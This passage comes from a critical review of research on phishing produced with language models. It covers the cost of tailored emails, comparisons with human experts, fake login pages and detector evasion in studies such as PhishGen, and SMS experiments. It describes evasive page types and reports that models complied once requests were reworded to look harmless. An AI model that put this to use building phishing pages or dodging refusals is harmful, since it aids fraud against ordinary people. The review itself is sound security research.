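The human expert spent seven minutes on each of 100 people and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of work per click. Using Heiding and colleagues' average wages, the labour for each click would cost about $17 in the United States ($34.55 an hour) and $1.10 at the global average ($2.25 an hour). The small models were therefore more than 50 times cheaper per click than an American expert, but less than four times cheaper than someone on the global average wage.

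Among people with public profiles, tailored emails got between four and five more clicks per 100 sent than generic ones. If the whole gain was due to tailoring, an attacker who would otherwise send generic emails would pay about 65 cents for each additional click, at $3 per 100 emails.

These figures exclude the work of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building theirs took 260 hours, worth about $16,000. Spread over a single campaign the size of the German one, that would be about $4 an email, over 100 times the running cost. Tailoring becomes cheap only when attackers reuse a system many times or get one from someone else. The figures also exclude other work people did in both studies, such as designing the instructions for the models. The German team also read every email and removed four with inappropriate content.

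Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Nobody has good data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they use conversion rates from online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%, and assume that a successful attack brings in $136. They acknowledge that the rates could be quite different for fraud but argue that the ranking of the methods would stay the same.

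The calculation overstates the cost of human experts because it allows 30 minutes of work for each of their emails, as if they had researched and written every one separately. They wrote one email and sent it to all 24 people in the group, which works out to a little over a minute per recipient, about the same as the calculation allows for an automated email. With American wages and the middle conversion rate, correcting this turns the experts' loss of $31 an hour into a gain of about $48, compared with $66 for the model. The correction applies only to groups whose members are similar enough to share a lure. For a varied group, someone would have to write many emails, and automation would regain most of its advantage.

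### Do models match human experts?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that fully automated emails perform on par with those of human experts. The click rates were nearly identical, but with about 25 people in each group, that could easily be a coincidence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the model's. That range includes an expert lead of 14 points, like the one in the German experiment, but excludes a lead of more than two to one, which the German experiment also found.

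A formatting mistake may also have affected the experts' result. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link accidentally covered the last few lines of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. The larger link may have attracted attention or made accidental clicks more likely, or the difference may be chance. If the mistake did add clicks, the experts' intended email would have had a click rate nearer 38%, lower than the model's.

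More importantly, the experts wrote one email for a whole group, while the model wrote one for each person, so the results cannot show which of them is better at tailoring.

Only Czybik and colleagues gave a human and a model the same task. Their expert used the same kind of public information as the models and chose from the same list of senders, which led to similar topics. The expert's click rate was 24.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 34%. The whole interval is above the models' 10.4%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the comparison involves only one human writer, a senior researcher specialising in phishing and security, and a typical criminal might not do as well.

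Apart from the different tasks, the most plausible reason one study found parity and the other did not is the quality of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best available in 2024, whereas the largest models in the German workflow had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the one that extracted facts from web pages had only 3 billion. Czybik and colleagues had to train the email-writing model further because small models often produced badly structured emails. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it wrote better profiles, but they did not measure whether these led to more clicks.

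Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding and colleagues offered volunteers $5, asked for their field of study and told them to expect marketing emails tailored to the information they gave. An email about a research opportunity in their field was roughly what they had signed up for. Volunteers like these might click on anything relevant to their work, which would hide differences between a good email and an excellent one. The German university's employees had not volunteered, and many presumably had no interest in the email's topic.

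A week before the first emails went out, the university had also warned the German employees that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. The information emails at the Dutch ministry cut clicks by 7 percentage points, so a warning could explain part of the gap in click rates, but probably not most of it. The warning might also have increased the human expert's lead, since alert readers are more likely to notice an odd detail in a weaker email.

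The difference in writing time makes the disagreement harder to explain. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to research and write emails by hand for four people. The German expert had seven minutes and still beat the models easily. With more time, the expert's lead might have been larger.

Spam filters probably had little effect on the results. The German university exempted the test emails from filtering, while those to the American volunteers had to pass ordinary filters. The exemption covered both human-written and model-written emails, so it would not have favoured either. It may not have raised the click rates much, because the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks.

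Having humans check the model's emails made no visible difference to the click rate, which was 56% with checking and 54% without, or 14 clicks in each group. Heiding and colleagues changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, usually by only a word or two, and corrected the research for 8%. They conclude that human checking is becoming redundant, but the groups were too small to reveal even a fairly large benefit.

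All the models in these two tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so the human lead in Germany is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. The 24.2% rate came from one expert who spent seven minutes on each email. Czybik and colleagues treat that rate as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but nothing in their experiment suggests that a stronger model could not exceed it.

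## Could the chatbots of 2023 build fake login pages?

A phishing email that asks for a password usually sends people to a fake login page. The visible part of the page imitates a real company's login form, and a hidden part passes whatever people type to the attacker. Many criminals use a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files, instead of building these parts themselves. Chatbots that write code offered another shortcut, and three papers from 2023 examined how well it worked. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results don't show what is possible in December 2026.

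In the first paper, *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* (May 2023), Saha Roy, Naragam and Nilizadeh had three computer science graduate students use GPT-3.5 to produce a plain login page and eight variants meant to evade detection. The researchers put the pages online briefly, without advertising them, but didn't score them. To imitate Amazon, each student needed 8 to 11 requests for a plain page and 1 to 7 more for each variant.

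Saha Roy and colleagues concluded that the students did about equally well whatever they knew about security, but their counts support this only loosely. Over the eight variants, the student with no security background needed 29 extra requests, the specialist needed 21, and the student who had taken some courses needed 18. Three people are too few to show whether expertise caused the difference. All three were also technically proficient, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a complete novice could do. The researchers suggested testing people without technical skills, but their next study used computer science students again.

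### Eight types of page

The next study, *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023), was much larger. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard on web pages as well as emails. The models refused requests that were openly about phishing but complied with ones that looked harmless.

Each model produced ten pages of each of eight types. The models also drafted the requests for these pages, so the scores describe largely automated output. Three raters gave a page a point for function only if it included everything requested. The table gives the number of pages out of ten that earned the point.

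| Page type | What it is | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain login page | A form that asks directly for a username and password | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| CAPTCHA page | A fake login page with a test meant to keep out automated programs | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| QR-code page | A page whose QR code leads to a phishing page | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Detector-evading page | A page designed to get past a particular automated phishing detector | 7 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
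| Embedded page (clickjacking) | A malicious page loaded inside a legitimate-looking one, sometimes invisibly | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Imitation pop-up (browser-in-the-browser) | A picture of a browser window, inside the real one, that asks for a password | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Changing-address page | A page whose web address is different at each visit | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Encoded-text page | A page whose text is readable on screen but disguised in its source code | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
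| Total out of 80 | | 65 | 72 | 64 | 41 |

Most of the variants are designed to evade the programs that security companies use to check suspicious pages for signs of phishing. These programs may be unable to pass a CAPTCHA or follow a QR code. The imitation pop-up is meant to deceive the victim instead. People are often told to check a page's address before typing a password, and the fake window displays an address that looks genuine.

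All four models scored 8 to 10 on plain login pages. The imitation pop-up was the hardest type, with 22 successes in 40 attempts across the four models, followed by the embedded page, with 23. Bard succeeded on only two pop-ups, and GPT-4 on eight.

Each cell in the table covers only ten pages, so small differences mean little. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. The totals are more informative, but they are less certain than they look because pages from the same model may share the same faults. Bard was clearly worse than the other three. GPT-4 scored about 9 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 20, so the two may have been equally good at including the requested elements.

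### How much did the pages look like the real ones?

GPT-4's advantage was clearer in the pages' appearance. The three coders rated every page from 1 (hardly any resemblance to the intended design) to 5 (almost indistinguishable from it), and Saha Roy and colleagues averaged the ratings. About half of GPT-4's pages scored above 4, the rating for a very close match that needs only minor changes. About 80% of Bard's scored 2.8 or less. The paper's sentence on GPT-3.5 and Claude is garbled, but it ranks both below GPT-4, so it probably means that only about one in ten of their pages scored above 4.

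Members of the research team with training in computer science gave these ratings, which could bias the scores in either direction. Raters with this training may notice flaws that most people would miss, but someone who has spent weeks getting chatbots to produce fake pages may be easily impressed by a good one. The paper also doesn't report how closely the coders agreed on appearance, although it does for the labelling of requests.

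Ordinary people might not use the scale the same way. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it on members of the public, who ignored its detailed descriptions and went by their general impression. Resemblance to the real page is also only a proxy for how well a fake deceives people. A victim seldom has the real page open for comparison and may not remember it well, so a page that scores 3 might fool many people. Even a score of 5 doesn't guarantee success, because the page's address might look wrong.

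A more serious weakness of the function scores, which Ji and colleagues also point out, is that the coders checked whether the requested parts were there, not whether the finished page worked from end to end. A page can have a password box, a button and code for passing on the password, and still lose everything people type. The scores are therefore better evidence that the models could identify the parts a page needed than that they could build a working page. However, a page had to include every requested part to pass, so some pages would have failed only because they lacked a minor feature.

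### Did security tools catch them?

Saha Roy and colleagues also tested whether security tools detect model-made pages as readily as human-made ones. They chose the 160 model-made pages with the best scores for appearance and function. GPT-4 made 63 of them, Claude 48, GPT-3.5 31 and Bard 18. Claude and GPT-3.5 had almost the same function totals, so Claude's lead over GPT-3.5 suggests that its pages looked better.

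For comparison, the researchers copied the designs of 140 phishing pages from a database run by APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports. Imitation pop-ups rarely appear in such databases, so the coders built 20 themselves. The team made all 320 pages harmless, put them online and reported them to three services that keep blocklists of known phishing addresses, including Google Safe Browsing. Many security tools rely on these lists. Every hour for up to a week, the team checked how many of 80 detection tools flagged each page.

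The detection scores of model-made and human-made pages did not differ significantly, and Saha Roy and colleagues concluded that the model-made pages were as hard to detect, or almost as hard. But the test could have missed a real difference. Their conclusion needs evidence that any difference was too small to matter, such as a narrow confidence interval, which they don't give.

The choice of human-made pages may also have favoured the models. Most of these designs came from a database that security companies already used, so some tools may have recognised them, and new human designs might have been harder to catch. The researchers also reported every page themselves, so the test measured how tools respond to a report, not how quickly they would have found the pages on their own. Real phishing pages may deceive people for some time before anyone reports them.

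Testing only the best pages can't show how a typical page would do, though it makes sense if attackers discard their failures, as the researchers assumed. The final version of *From Chatbots to Phishbots?*, published in 2024, partly addresses this by comparing all 320 model-made pages with 320 human-made ones. The researchers again found no significant difference for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, but tools caught Bard's evasive pages more often. Saha Roy and colleagues attribute this to Bard's lower quality, including evasive features it failed to implement.

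However, the make-up of the larger human-made group is unclear. The final version still says that 140 designs came from the database, and the 40 pop-ups the coders built would bring the total to 180, not 320.

### Can software recognise a request for a fake page?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that phishing emails are just regular emails applies less well to login pages. Someone who asks a chatbot for a complete fake login page has to describe more of the fraud, including that the page should imitate a company's and send the passwords to someone else. The full request may look suspicious even if separate requests for each part would look harmless.

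Saha Roy and colleagues used this to build a defence, a small language model trained to classify requests as phishing or harmless. They tested it on partial conversations, adding one request at a time, and it classified 96% of 1,232 correctly. It did about as well on requests written by Claude and Bard, although its training examples came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

About half of the test conversations were for phishing, a far higher share than a real chatbot would see. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. If one web-design conversation in 1,000 were for phishing, the classifier would flag about 40 innocent conversations for every phishing conversation it caught. A company could use it to select conversations for a closer check, but blocking everything it flagged would mostly obstruct legitimate web designers.

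The researchers also reported the weakness to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before releasing their requests. Google gave the highest severity rating to the weakness in Bard, the model that had produced the worst pages.

### Copying an existing page

Saha Roy's teams asked for pages that resembled a company's design, while Begou, Vinoy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Dark Side of AI*, had ChatGPT clone a targeted website. They also had it add code for stealing information and explored whether it could automate the deployment of such attacks on a large scale.

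The high function scores in the other study don't show that the same models could copy a company's page. Designing a lookalike is a different task, because the model can keep its own page short instead of handling whatever code the company's developers wrote.

By October 2023, ChatGPT and Bard had begun to accept images, so there was less need to describe a design in words. Saha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate a well-known company's login form from a picture of it. They published one example and did not score it.

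## How convincing and how functional are the login pages that newer models build?

Ji and colleagues tested whether fake pages work and how they look to people outside the research team, neither of which the 2023 studies of such pages had tested. They ran the pages with made-up passwords and recruited 61 members of the public to compare them with the real pages. Their study covers 14 models and 30,192 requests.

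Each request was for an imitation of the login page of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook or the US bank Wells Fargo, with code to store what visitors typed. Some requests contained only a written description, while others added the real page's code or a screenshot of the page. Only ten of the 14 models accept images, so the other four, all uncensored, never received a screenshot.

A program tested each page by opening it, typing in invented details and pressing the button. The page counted as functional only if a file on the same computer then contained those details. The researchers didn't correct the code by hand, because they wanted to know what someone who can't program could achieve. They left out the later stages of an attack, such as putting the page online and keeping it there.

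### From request to working page

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 30,192 | | 100% |
| Answered | 29,217 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Valid pages | 28,121 | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Functional pages | 10,889 | 38.7% | 36.1% |

Most of the pages that failed did so at the last step. The most common fault was not storing the data, which accounted for 41% of the pages that didn't work.

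A page counted as valid if it wasn't blank or visibly broken. The study's raters found the pages they saw only slightly similar to the real ones, so Ji and colleagues are too generous when they call the valid pages visually plausible in their conclusion.

The final 36% success rate includes a second round of attempts. The researchers picked out 9,383 first-round outputs with problems such as missing brand elements or a wrong layout, revised the requests and tried again. The rate would presumably have been lower without this second round.

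The figure is also an average over the models tested, most of which are small. GPT 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini received 21% of the requests but produced 44% of the functional pages. A criminal who could choose would use one of these, so the results for individual models matter more than the average.

The 97% answer rate is weak evidence that models will help with fraud. Only 4,736 requests, about 16%, used the word "phishing", and all of those went to uncensored models. The other ten models were asked for a site that resembled a famous one, which is also a common exercise for people learning web design. Ji and colleagues count every answer as a bypassed safeguard, but many of these requests may have been too innocuous to trigger one. They also reworded requests to avoid refusals, so the rate doesn't show how often models answer ordinary requests.

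### How similar did the pages look?

The raters saw each imitation next to the genuine page and scored the resemblance from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The mean was 2.02, or about "slightly similar". GPT 4.1 had the highest mean, 3.05, or about "moderately similar", followed by Gemini with 2.94. Each model's mean comes from about 40 ratings, so the difference between these two could easily be due to chance. Wells Fargo, whose login page is the most crowded, had the lowest mean of the four brands (about 1.7, against 2.0 to 2.2 for the others).

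In 2023, about half of GPT-4's pages scored above 4. This result doesn't show that newer models build worse pages, because the 2023 raters belonged to the research team and used different descriptions of each score.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ji and colleagues call this moderate to good, but Krippendorff recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Averaging about ten ratings for each combination of model and brand reduces this noise.

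The choice of pages is a bigger problem because it gives rare pages too much weight. The researchers had GPT 5 group pages by similarity to the original, then drew two to five pages for each model and brand so that every level of quality appeared. For example, GPT 5's imitations of Amazon averaged 3.00, although 92% of all its Amazon pages didn't show the brand's name. The raters may have seen mainly the exceptions, so the 2.02 is not a reliable estimate of how the average page looked.

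The scale also lacks a benchmark, because Ji and colleagues report no ratings for the phishing kits they collected, which criminals had used in real attacks. Without those ratings, readers can't tell what score a page needs to deceive people.

An automated comparison of page code was even less informative. It gave almost every model a similarity score of 0.92 to 0.99 out of 1, including Phi-3.5 Vision, a small Microsoft model whose pages human raters scored 1.3 on average. Two pages can have nearly the same text and structure but look completely different.

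When raters explained their scores, they most often mentioned style and layout, followed by a missing or broken logo. Image-recognition software found the brand's name on 84% of valid pages but its logo on only 18%.

The figure for logos is probably too low, because the software found no Wells Fargo logo on any page, including 19 pages from real phishing kits. Phishpedia, a phishing detector that works by recognising logos, flagged 9 of those 19 kit pages and 35% of GPT 4.1's imitations of Wells Fargo, so at least some of these pages must have carried something that passed for the bank's logo. When the Wells Fargo pages are excluded, the software found logos on 24% of generated pages.

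### What does a screenshot add?

The 2023 models worked mainly from text. A screenshot should help a vision-language model reproduce details that are hard to describe, such as spacing and the exact shade of a button.

| What the model received | Mean rating | Pages with a logo | Pages in the largest group of near-identical pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written description (three versions) | 1.9–2.1 | 14–16% | 46–56% |
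| Description and page code | 1.4 | 6% | 59% |
| Description and screenshot (three versions) | 2.4–2.5 | 30–31% | 61–65% |

Pages built with a screenshot had higher ratings than those built from a description alone, and about twice as many logos. They were also less varied.

However, the rows cover different sets of models. Only the first two include the four uncensored models, whose pages were among the least convincing. Among the ten vision-language models, the share of pages with a logo rises from about 18% without a screenshot to 30% with one, so the true gain is less than double. The gain in ratings is probably smaller too, at about half a point if the raters saw each type of page in proportion to how many there were. The uncensored models may also explain some of the difference in variety, since their pages varied more than those of the commercial models.

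The refusal rates need the same correction, because the uncensored models answered nearly everything and so raised the answer rates for requests without a screenshot. Ji and colleagues' figures imply that the vision-language models refused about 2% of requests with only a description, 5% of those with a screenshot and 12% of those with page code. Perhaps a model is more likely to treat a request as copying when it receives part of the original page.

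The researchers shortened the page code to fit it into the request, which probably removed much of what determines the page's appearance. The poor ratings for page code therefore don't show how a model would do with the full code, which specifies the page exactly.

Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, also had models copy a website from a screenshot, but they used coding agents, which can create files, run the code they write and react to errors without a person's help. Each model received five differently worded requests to copy the same site. The paper reports 40 models, but its results table lists 37.

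OpenAI's GPT-5 family made the closest copies. GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex had similarity scores of 92% to 100%, and GPT-5.1-Codex had 54%. No other model exceeded 31%, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores are relative, with the closest copy in the study set to 100% and the least similar to 0%, so a score of 96% doesn't mean a page was 96% identical to the original.

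The measure is also crude because it compares screenshots pixel by pixel, so a good copy shifted slightly down the page could score badly. GPT-5-Codex's top score comes from just two screenshots, since only two of its five sites ran. Malloy and Tegawende suggest that taking longer and using more tools led to closer copies, but much of that pattern comes from the GPT models, which may simply have been better at the task.

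Sixteen of the 37 models produced no site that ran. The results section reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused, but the methods section reports no refusals. A refusal would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 processed only about 520 tokens, while most models processed hundreds of thousands.

Most of the other failures had little to do with the ability to design a page. Llama 4 Maverick scored zero, although it gave Ji and colleagues a valid page for 98% of their requests. Malloy and Tegawende think many models couldn't operate the programming environment properly, and they note that some of the failed sites needed only small changes to run. How capable a model appears can therefore depend on the set-up used to test it.

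Malloy and Tegawende checked whether a site started and displayed a page, not whether it stored passwords. A page's appearance is a poor guide to how well it works. *UI2App* (2026) tested six newer vision-language models that built harmless web applications from screenshots, and the leader on working interactions scored 4.5 times as high as the model with the best-looking pages. Keeping data as a user moved between pages was especially hard, with five models scoring 3.5 or less and the best scoring 15.8. This weakness may hardly matter for phishing, because a fake login page needs only one form and somewhere to store its contents, which is a much easier task.

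### Which models built working pages?

The next table shows Ji and colleagues' results for each model. The shares of pages that were functional and that included the brand's name are calculated from valid pages only. For the uncensored models, these shares combine requests that mentioned phishing with requests that did not.

| Model | Type | Functional | Showed the brand's name | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
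| GPT 4.1 | Commercial | 89.7% | 94% | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 79.1% | 81% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Commercial | 70.9% | 97% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Open-weight | 50.5% | 94% | 2.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | Open-weight | 42.0% | 95% | 1.8 |
| Daredevil 8B | Uncensored | 36.0% | 96% | 1.9 |
| GPT 5 | Commercial | 33.6% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open-weight | 31.8% | 92% | 2.0 |
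| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | Uncensored | 30.5% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Open-weight | 23.2% | 93% | 1.6 |
| OpenVoid 8B | Uncensored | 18.0% | 90% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | Open-weight | 17.2% | 86% | 1.7 |
| Dolphin 8B | Uncensored | 12.4% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Open-weight | 4.0% | 75% | 1.3 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that commercial models are a greater threat than uncensored ones. The table supports this for the models they tested, but they count Llama 4, which anyone can download, as commercial because they used it through an online service. The three best models probably outperform most of the others because they are larger and more capable in general, rather than because of how their developers distribute them.

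The uncensored models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary open-weight models of about that size did better in some cases and worse in others, which suggests that the uncensored models failed because they were small. Ji and colleagues limit their conclusion to small models for this reason. Someone who removed the refusals from a model like Llama 4 might get much better results.

The uncensored models also did better when the request mentioned phishing. About 29% of their valid pages worked, compared with 20% otherwise.

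All these models were at least a year old in December 2026. The version of GPT 4.1 dates from April 2025, and the version of Gemini, one of Google's lightest models, dates from June 2025. Current models could therefore do at least this well if they complied.

The best performers built pages cheaply. A page from Gemini took 22 seconds and cost about 0.2 cents, or roughly 0.3 cents per functional page. A page from GPT 5 took 93 seconds and cost 71 cents. Only 27% of GPT 5's requests led to a functional page, so each functional page cost about $2.60. These figures leave out the researchers' work on the requests.

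### Why did GPT 5 leave out the brand?

GPT 5 is the outlier in the table. The version tested was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It was newer and generally stronger than GPT 4.1, but only a third of its valid pages worked, and only a tenth showed the name of the company they were supposed to imitate. Ji and colleagues found that its pages were mostly generic login forms.

These two results make GPT 5 far less useful for phishing than its functional rate suggests. The functionality test counts any page that records what people type, even if it doesn't resemble the target. GPT 5 put the brand's name on 161 pages, so at most 8% of its 2,072 requests could have produced a page that both worked and named the brand. GPT 4.1 must have produced at least 1,654 such pages, or 80%.

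Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. GPT 5 produced a valid page every time it answered, and its close relatives made the best copies in Malloy and Tegawende's test. The unbranded pages also remained after a second round in which the researchers looked for missing brand elements.

A better explanation is that GPT-5 was avoiding harm without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based mainly on the apparent intent behind a request, which works badly when the request could be either innocent or malicious.

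The newer method scores the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, and the reward is h × s. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so its reward is low. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model gets the highest reward by supplying the harmless part or suggesting a safe alternative. A working login form with no organization's name on it would be a good example of such an answer.

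About 21% of GPT 5's valid pages sent visitors to another address without recording what they had typed, compared with 2% of GPT 4.1's. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a harmless pattern that may suppress password theft, but they don't claim to know the cause. GPT 5 also refused more often when the target was a financial company, declining 24% of requests for Wells Fargo and 22% for PayPal, compared with 16% for Amazon and 12% for Facebook.

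The evidence is still circumstantial. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss fake login pages, and they describe GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1. Ordinary good practice could also explain some of the pages that stored nothing, since a careful programmer doesn't save passwords in a plain file. The text that accompanied the code would help settle the question, but Ji and colleagues don't report it. A model trained this way should explain what it has left out, whereas a model that made a mistake would present the page as complete.

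If it was a safety behaviour, it was incomplete, because GPT 5 still produced 565 pages that recorded what people typed, and related models in the other study made close copies. Malloy and Tegawende worded their requests differently and used agents that could work for several minutes, and either could explain the difference.

### Do models build better pages than criminals already have?

Phishing kits for Facebook already exist, so a criminal who wants a fake Facebook page doesn't need a language model. Ji and colleagues therefore compared the generated pages with kits from real attacks. They began with 4,409 kits collected between July 2021 and March 2025 and kept the 64 that imitated one of the four brands in their study.

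The researchers report that 37 of the 64 kits (57.8%) were functional, compared with 38.7% of generated pages, but that GPT 4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini exceeded the rate for kits. They couldn't check whether another 13 kits would send stolen passwords anywhere, because each had only a placeholder where the criminal's own address should be. They counted these 13 as failures, although a placeholder may only mean that nobody had configured that copy yet.

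Without the unverifiable kits, 37 of 51 (about 73%) were functional, slightly above Gemini's 70.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the kits, about 59% to 83%, includes the rates for both Gemini and Llama 4 (79.1%), and only GPT 4.1 is clearly ahead of the kits.

Even this comparison is not like for like, because the researchers tested the two groups differently. A generated page had to save dummy details in a local file, while for a kit they checked the address where it would send stolen details. A kit could fail because its code was incomplete, which might reflect how someone collected the copy more than what the criminal used.

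The kits' pages were more elaborate than the models' pages, averaging about 28,600 tokens of code compared with 200 to 800, depending on the model. The kits also often included the company's logo as an image file. Leaving out Wells Fargo, 60% of kits displayed a recognisable logo, compared with 24% of generated pages. GPT 4.1 was again an exception, at 85%.

The success rate of the average kit may not matter much to criminals, because they can test a kit once and keep using it if it works. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research that found kits with the same landing-page script on an average of 47 domains. If a good kit already exists for imitating a brand, even a model that succeeds nine times in ten offers little improvement, except that it can produce many different versions.

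Models should help most with login pages that no phishing kit covers, such as those of a regional bank or a single employer's staff portal. De la Hoz (2025) reported in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* that criminals had used a commercial AI site builder to make working imitations of sign-in pages.

Ji and colleagues deliberately left out less famous brands because a poor imitation of an obscure company's website might only show that the model had seldom seen it, which would confuse a comparison of the models' skills. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it limits the study to the targets for which criminals need models least. Models might do worse on unfamiliar brands when given only a description. A screenshot would presumably make up for some of this, so it could help more in imitating a small company than in imitating Amazon.

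### Can a detector recognise the pages by their logos?

Phishpedia looks for a logo in a screenshot and compares it with known logos. If a page carries a bank's logo but its address doesn't belong to the bank, the page is probably fake. Ji and colleagues used only the logo-matching part, which flagged 15.5% of the generated pages, compared with 53% of the phishing kits.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers had tested Phishpedia on 451,514 real phishing pages. It caught 61% to 70% of them, depending on how current its list of logos was, and 74% to 88% of those that imitated brands on the list. It also wrongly flagged 16% of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites, about the same as the share of generated pages it caught.

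The low detection rate for generated pages is partly due to their poor quality. Phishpedia relies on logos to identify phishing pages, and most of the models rarely reproduced logos. It flagged 67% of GPT 4.1's pages and 48% of Gemini's, but only 6% of GPT 5's, which seldom imitated a brand. The detector did best against the models whose pages were the most convincing. It caught 87% of GPT 4.1's imitations of Facebook, compared with 54% of those from phishing kits.

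Phishpedia caught only 20% of Llama 4's pages, although most of them worked and displayed the brand's name. Its detection rate also varied widely by brand. It flagged 36% of the model's Facebook imitations and 2% of its PayPal imitations, even though the image-recognition software found logos on 44% of the PayPal pages.

Names may be a better clue than logos, since 84% of the generated pages displayed the brand's name. Ji and colleagues suggest treating a brand name next to a login or payment form as a warning sign. Vision-language models could help read such pages. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Gemini correctly identified the brand on 94.59% of pages, and the open-weight model Qwen did so on 91.97%. The researchers also found that text in a page's address or code could mislead the models. After identifying the brand, a detector must still check whether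 the page's address belongs to the company.

Generated pages may also have a recognisable style. Ji and colleagues found that the models' login forms often set spacing and rounded corners but left fonts and line heights to the browser, whereas the four genuine pages specified them. They propose this pattern as a sign of model-written pages but haven't built a detector based on it. Honest developers also use language models to build websites, so a detector using this sign alone would flag many harmless login pages.

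## What has been shown for text messages, phone calls and live conversation?

Most research on model-written phishing concerns email. Of the 56 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, three cover text messages, three cover voice calls and six cover phishing through conversation. Nearly all the rest are about email, including the QR-code test by Weinz and colleagues. The experiments on other channels also have much smaller samples. Bethany and colleagues emailed about 9,000 employees, whereas the main experiments involved 25 people for texts, 240 for calls and 60 for face-to-face conversation. The people in these smaller experiments also knew they were in a study. They ranked printed messages, played a role or answered questions about a conversation they had agreed to have.

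### Text messages for 25 people

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026) compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages by students. Forty-one volunteers told the researchers about their job, their hobbies and something in their home that they had recently posted about on social media. Twenty-five of them came back for an interview, where each received 12 printed messages tailored to them, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click and marked the point above which they would click. The researchers didn't tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing.

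Participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages (42 of 150) and 21.3% of the students' (32 of 150). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's (p = 0.147). On a scale from 1 (most convincing) to 12 (least convincing), GPT-4's messages and the students' had nearly the same average rank, 6.41 and 6.59. Francia and colleagues conclude that they have shown neither that GPT-4 is better nor that the two are equal. They estimate that a study would need about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

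The students were an undemanding benchmark. They were 99 undergraduates with some instruction in phishing, who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each for extra credit. However, the researchers discarded about a third of the submissions as incomplete or clearly unusable, which favored the students in the comparison.

The links probably put the students' messages at a disadvantage. Most of the students (71%) typed a placeholder instead of a web address, which the researchers replaced with a shortened link. Only one of GPT-4's messages needed this replacement. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links worried them, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from having more believable addresses. Telling the students to invent an address might have narrowed the gap.

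GPT-4 also wrote longer messages, averaging 338 characters against the students' 238, and participants were more willing to click on longer ones. Adjusting for topic and length reduced the odds ratio in GPT-4's favour from 1.43 to 1.16, where 1 means no difference. Adjusting for length may not be appropriate, though, because if longer messages are more convincing, writing them is part of what GPT-4 did well.

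The topic made a clearer difference than the writer. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted. The lead for job-related messages remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That lead is a little surprising, because several participants thought a text was the wrong way for an employer to reach them. One said their workplace had told staff that genuine messages would come only by email. The printed messages didn't show a sender's phone number, and on a real phone an unfamiliar number might make a message claiming to be from work look more suspicious.

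Local news coverage in September 2026 was less cautious than the paper. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* said that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than human-written ones. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) said that AI "often exceeded" humans in deceptiveness. Both articles gave the 28% and 21% figures without the uncertainty around them and described them as how often messages "fooled" people, although nobody in the study clicked on anything.

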